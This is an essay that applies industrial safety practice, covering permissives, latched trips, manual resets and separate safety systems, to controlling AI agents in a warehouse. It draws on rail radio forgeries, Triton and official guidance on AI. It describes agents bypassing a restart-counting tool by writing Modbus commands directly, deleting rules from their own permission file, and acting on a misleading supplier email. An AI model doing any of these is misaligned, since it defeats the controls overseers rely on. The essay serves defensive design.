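If the compressor's controller uses Modbus, an agent that can run commands on the same network could get around the warehouse's table of permitted actions by writing the eight bytes itself, bypassing the tool that counts restarts. Even an agent that isn't malicious might do this if the restart tool returned an error and it looked for another way to do its job. So the warehouse should put a gateway in front of the controller that accepts only signed requests from one service and enforces the limit on restarts. The agent that reads email should be in a different zone, with no route to the controller. The objections that hold back power companies hardly apply here, because a delay of a few milliseconds matters little to an agent that thinks for several seconds.

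Select-before-operate also suits agents because they can choose the wrong device, the kind of mistake it was meant to catch. Before a restart, the gateway could reply to the selection with "freezer 3, −5 °C, compressor off", and ordinary code could compare that with the alarm that started the run. If the model has confused freezer 3 with freezer 2, the reply won't match the alarm. This check would not stop an agent that an attacker has misled about the alarm itself.

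Quality flags take little work to pass on, but they are easily lost, and a reading often reaches a language model as just "−5" in a line of text. The software should keep the flag and the time of measurement next to the number. An instrument whose reading is marked as bad shouldn't count as one of the two that justify a restart.

The predictive model is the hardest to carry over. A freezer has a heat leak and a compressor of known power, which is why an attacker needs most of a night to hide ten degrees, but no equation predicts the next email. A detector may learn that a supplier usually writes on Mondays and signs off in a certain way, but a thief with access to the mailbox can copy both. More importantly, nothing limits how much one email can change. A single message can replace a supplier's bank account details completely, and a genuine change looks as abrupt as a forged one.

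Bookkeeping rules are the closest equivalent to physical laws. The opening balance plus receipts minus payments must equal the closing balance, and the pallets that came in minus those that left must be on the shelves. If a webhook reports that a customer paid €4,800 and the bank balance never rises, the residual is €4,800, which even a patient attacker can't disguise as noise. An agent can use this check to verify that money arrived, but not that the account in a supplier's email belongs to the supplier.

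## Interlocks, trips and manual resets

The warehouse's table of triggers and actions covers restarting a compressor but not stopping one. Industrial engineers usually let a cheap switch stop a machine without anyone's approval, but they don't let the same switch start it.

### Permissives, interlocks and trips

Four events might affect a compressor in the warehouse:

| Event | Can it start the compressor? | Can it stop the compressor? | Role |
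|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes have passed since the last stop | No, but nothing can start it before then | No | Permissive |
| Someone opens the access panel | No | Yes | Interlock |
| The refrigerant's pressure passes its limit | No | Yes, until a person resets it | Trip |
| The thermostat calls for cooling | Yes, if the other three allow it | No | Ordinary control |

A permissive is a condition that must hold before an action can begin, but it doesn't trigger the action. For example, a compressor that is allowed to start after ten minutes still stays off until something calls for cooling. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition holds, and usually stops the action if the condition no longer holds. A trip automatically moves a system to its safe state, the condition in which it does least harm if nothing more is done. For a compressor, that normally means off. Engineers use these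 words loosely, and many call all three "interlocks".

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an interlock on a movable guard to prevent a dangerous machine from starting while the guard is open, and to send a stop command if someone opens the guard later. If a person could reach the moving parts before the danger has passed, a lock must also keep the guard shut until it has.

The same regulation requires the machine to stop, or not start, if part of the interlock is missing or fails. Engineers often do this with a circuit that carries current only while everything is in order. An open guard, a cut cable or a power failure interrupts the current and stops the machine. Loss of signal therefore counts as a demand to stop, so a loose connector will occasionally stop a machine that is otherwise working properly.

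Shutting down when a signal is lost works only where stopping is safe. If a freezer's thermostat loses its temperature probe, switching off the compressor would let the stock thaw, so some controllers run it on a fixed timer instead. Other safety equipment, such as a pump that sprays water on a fire, needs power to act. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires operators to monitor the circuits of such equipment for breaks and to provide backup power.

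### Why protection runs separately

If one controller both ran the compressor and protected it from high pressure, a single crash could cause the danger and disable the protection. Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and a separate pressure cutout fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the two fail independently, the compressor is wrecked about once in 1,000 years, compared with about once in ten years if the controller does both jobs.

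Under IEC 61511, the ordinary control system should be independent enough that its faults don't compromise the safety system. The corresponding standard for machinery is ISO 13849. According to IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' research institute, designers applying it ask whether each hazard could cause irreversible injury, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way. The answers determine how reliable the safety function must be, on a scale from a to e. At level a, it may fail dangerously up to once in 10,000 hours, or a little over a year, and at level e, up to once in ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years.

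For its more demanding designs, ISO 13849 requires at least 65 out of 100 points for measures against shared causes of failure, such as heat or dirt. Leuze, which sells safety sensors, warns in *Control functions* that nobody can assess a function's safety once its safety sensor is connected to a standard controller.

A separate system also changes less often. The warehouse may revise its agent's prompt every week, but the pressure cutout can stay the same for years, so an old test of it is still useful evidence.

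### A compressor trips at night

Suppose the compressor has a cutout set to 24 bar and wired straight into the motor's circuit. One night, the fan that cools the refrigerant jams:

| Time | What happens | Pressure | Latch | Compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The fan jams | 16 bar | Clear | Running |
| 02:14 | The pressure passes the limit | 25 bar | Set | Stops |
| 02:20 | The pressure returns to normal | 11 bar | Set | Off |
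| 03:00 | The thermostat calls for cooling | 11 bar | Set | Off |
| 07:40 | A technician frees the fan and presses reset | 10 bar | Clear | Off |
| 07:42 | The technician presses start | 15 bar | Clear | Running |

The goods begin to warm and the compressor is drawing no power, so two kinds of instrument now indicate that it has failed. The warehouse's table would let the agent restart it once, but the latch has recorded the trip and prevents a restart. The pressure is normal again only because the compressor has stopped, so the normal reading is no evidence that the fault has gone. Without the latch, the compressor could start and trip every few minutes until the motor burned out.

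The table needs a permissive here that lets the agent restart a compressor only if no trip is latched. A compressor that is drawing no power may have broken down, or its protection may have shut it down, and these call for opposite responses.

The logic fits in two lines. Let U be true while the pressure is above the limit, R when someone operates the reset, G while the panel is closed, S when a start command arrives, and P while the permissives hold. A prime marks a value from a moment earlier, and ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". Leaving out the ordinary stop button:

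latch = U ∨ (latch′ ∧ ¬R)

run = G ∧ ¬latch ∧ (run′ ∨ (S ∧ P))

P can't start anything without S. Opening the panel makes G false and stops the compressor. Closing it doesn't restart the compressor, because run′ is now false and S has to occur again. Pressing reset while the pressure is still high doesn't clear the latch, because U alone keeps it set. When the pressure is normal, the reset clears the latch, but the compressor stays off until someone starts it.

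Under ISO 13849, a manual reset must be a separate, deliberate action. It may take effect only if all safety functions are working, and it must not set anything in motion. The controller reacts when the person releases the button, so a taped-down button cannot keep cancelling trips. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, a reset likewise may permit a restart but must not cause one. Dold's *Manual start* adds that IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, prescribes a manual start for emergency stop devices.

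At 07:40 the thermostat is still calling for cooling. If that call counted as a start command, the reset would start the motor while the technician might still have a hand near the fan. The trip therefore has to take the thermostat out of automatic mode until someone presses start.

Sometimes the person at the reset button can't see the whole danger zone. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* describes a remedy with one reset button inside the zone and another outside. The machine accepts a start command only after someone has pressed both within a limited time, so that person has to go in and look. A reset button in a phone app would satisfy the two equations above without anybody looking at the fan.

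According to a manual hosted by ManualsHive, a robot's emergency stop requires a manual reset, but its protective stop may reset automatically. A robot that stops when someone steps too close could therefore resume once that person leaves.

### Less evidence to stop than to start

The costs explain most of this asymmetry. The threshold for acting on a doubtful event, F/(F + M), comes out very differently for a stop and a restart, because the two losses change places. Suppose a needless stop costs the warehouse a €180 visit from a technician, and running on with a real fault destroys a €9,000 compressor:

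threshold for stopping = 180 / (180 + 9,000) ≈ 2%

threshold for restarting = 9,000 / (9,000 + 180) ≈ 98%

The compressor should run only while the chance of a fault is below 2%. A weak reading can therefore justify stopping it, but restarting it requires evidence strong enough to give 98% confidence that the fault has gone.

The rule reverses when stopping is expensive. Suppose the technician is a day away and stopping the freezer would spoil €27,000 of stock. A needless stop now costs €27,180. Missing a real fault still costs only €9,000 more than stopping, because the stock is lost either way. The probability of a real fault needed to justify stopping rises to 27,180/36,180, or about 75%, so one odd reading is no longer enough.

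A low threshold for stopping a machine also helps attackers. Under IEC 60204-1, stop functions override the related start functions, so anyone who can send a stop command can keep the machine from running.

### Trains that strangers could stop

Poland's railways use a radio signal to make trains brake in an emergency. In August 2023, unauthorized people broadcast it repeatedly. According to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023), signals sent one Friday night in the northwest delayed more than 20 connections. Two days later, police near the other end of the country arrested two men, one of them a police officer, who were accused of sending the signal three times that morning. AP's *Poland is investigating disruptions to train traffic from unauthorized radio signals* reports that the signals there halted five passenger trains and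 a cargo train. PAP's *No indication of Russian role in train interference says security official* counts nearly 100 trains halted or delayed over the weekend.

The signal had no encryption or authentication, and instructions for producing it were public. The Polish security website Niebezpiecznik, quoted by Notes from Poland, therefore refused to call the incidents hacking.

The railway operator said that passengers had been in no danger, though prosecutors charged the two men with causing imminent danger to land traffic. The operator had an interest in sounding reassuring, but it also explained in *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* that the radio system is separate from traffic control and can't affect it. A forged signal could stop a train but couldn't give the next one false permission to proceed.

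The Polish design kept the harm from each forgery fairly small, but it didn't limit the number of forgeries. Poland's railway is also the main route for military aid to Ukraine, as AP notes, so a stop that is safe for passengers could still be harmful.

A weakness in American freight trains, CVE-2025-1727, is more serious because the brake command itself may be dangerous. A device on the last car reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes when the locomotive sends a command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) reports that the radio messages rely on a checksum, so an attacker with a software-defined radio can compose a valid brake command.

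Such a command could stop the train suddenly and could also cause the brakes to fail. Air brakes use stored compressed air that takes time to refill, so repeated braking can presumably exhaust it. False stops could therefore leave the train unable to make a real one, so the usual argument for accepting weak evidence, that a false stop leaves the system safe, may not hold here.

CISA knew of no attack that had used the weakness, and nobody can exploit it over the internet. The railroads' association is working on new equipment and protocols. Siemens' *SSB-065467* states that the company plans no software fix because the fault is in the protocol, not its product.

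Machine standards allow for stops that do harm. The European Union requires that a lift's stopping action not injure the people inside, and that a crane's load not fall if the power fails. ISO (2006) exempts machines from its emergency-stop standard if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
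- **Category 2** brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0, which cuts the power immediately, is a poor choice for a machine that needs power to brake.

### Triton

A separate safety system doesn't help if an attacker takes it over. In 2017, attackers installed malware, later called Triton, on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were supposed to shut the plant down if conditions became dangerous. They were separate from the ordinary controls, but engineers programmed them from a computer that the attackers had gained access to.

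Each controller had a key switch, a physical permissive that had to be in the "program" position before anyone could load new software. A remote attacker couldn't turn the key, but someone at the plant had left it in that position.

When a check between a controller's redundant processors failed, some controllers moved to their safe state and shut down part of the plant. The shutdown led investigators to the attackers' software. FireEye, a security company that investigated, thought with moderate confidence that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

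Someone who controls a safety system can trip a plant when nothing is wrong, which is expensive but obvious. Disabling the trip is worse, because the plant runs normally until the pressure rises too high, and an attacker who also controls the ordinary equipment can choose when that happens.

A coding agent that can edit its own permission file is in a similar position to those controllers. The file may forbid payments to unchecked accounts, but the agent can delete that line before paying, either on its own or because someone misled it. The warehouse should keep such rules where the agent's account can't write to them, and require a person to unlock them for each change and lock them again afterwards.

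### Official advice on AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary advice for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The *Principles* state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false data.

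CISA and its partners accept other uses. They describe predictive models working close to the equipment, for example to detect early signs of a fault, and language models mostly on the business side, perhaps with data exported from the plant. They prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system lasting access to it. They also recommend that operators:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop;
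- set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control;
- add the ways in which the AI system can fail to their existing safety procedures;
- train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses, and to keep the skills they need to run the plant by hand.

The last point is easy to neglect. Manual control is a poor fallback if nobody has practised it for three years.

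By this standard, the warehouse's table is a little too permissive in letting an agent restart a compressor without asking. A person could approve each restart. But code can check the two instruments and confirm that no trip is latched, so the decision doesn't need a language model. An ordinary controller could make the single restart attempt, and the agent could explain the situation to the technician.

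### Latching an agent's permissions

In May 2026, six agencies published broader advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Several of its measures resemble a plant's safety system. Operators should set constraints that agents cannot override, and people, not agents, should decide in advance which actions need approval. Software should automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, which amounts to a trip. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop by default and refer the matter to a person.

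The guidance gives less detail on how to end such a restriction, and latching would be useful here. Suppose the warehouse's payment gateway blocks the agent's payments after it tries to pay an unchecked account. If the block ended after an hour without further attempts, the agent could start again with the misleading email still in its memory. The hour without attempts, like the normal pressure at 02:20, shows only that the block worked. Someone should find out what misled the agent and remove it before resetting the gateway.

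The agent must not be able to operate that reset, either directly or through another agent. The reset also shouldn't release the payments that built up in the meantime, or forty of them might go out as soon as the manager clicks. As with the compressor, the manager should first restore the permission and then separately choose which payments to start.

The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The other agents' approval is worth less than it appears if they all run on the same model and read the same email, because an engineer would count these as common causes of failure. Using ordinary code to check against the list of supplier accounts would add more protection than their approval.

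When a trip latches, a person has to reset it, even if it was false. If one suspicious payment latched the whole agent, it would not respond to a freezer alarm that night. The gateway should therefore block only payments and still let the agent call the technician. Any employee could be allowed to trigger that block, since a needless one usually costs no more than a late fee.

### Work that stops halfway

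A compressor is normally safe when it is off, but an agent may be in the middle of something. The result depends on where it stops:

| When the agent stops | What it leaves behind | A better way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before it sends a payment | An unpaid invoice | Stop at once |
| After the bank accepts the payment, before the invoice is updated | An invoice that looks unpaid, which another run may pay again | Update the invoice, then stop |
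| After moving 600 of 1,000 supplier records to a new database | Two incomplete databases | Return to the old database |
| After telling half the customers about a new delivery date | Customers with different information | Ask a person whether to continue or send a correction |

Stopping at once is the agent's version of category 0, in which the software ends the program and withdraws its access. The second row needs something like category 1, in which the current step finishes before access ends. But if the agent is being stopped because an attacker may have misled it, it shouldn't finish the step itself. Ordinary code can update the invoice instead, as long as it recorded the payment's identifier before sending the order and can check with the bank whether the payment went through.

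Designers can sometimes create a safe state where there was none. In the third row, the agent could copy the supplier records instead of moving them, and staff could keep using the old database until code had checked all 1,000 copies. If the agent stopped after 600, nobody would need to repair anything, because the old database would still be complete, provided that any changes made during the copying also went into it.

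The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends rollback, meaning a return to known-good agent behavior. Rollback can restore last week's prompt and tools, but it can't recover a payment or take back an email a customer has read. The guidance separately calls for ways to reverse an agent's actions after a task, but some actions can't be reversed. Before the agent begins a series of steps with no safe stopping point between them, the software should run every check it can, because after the first step even a correct decision to stop may do harm.
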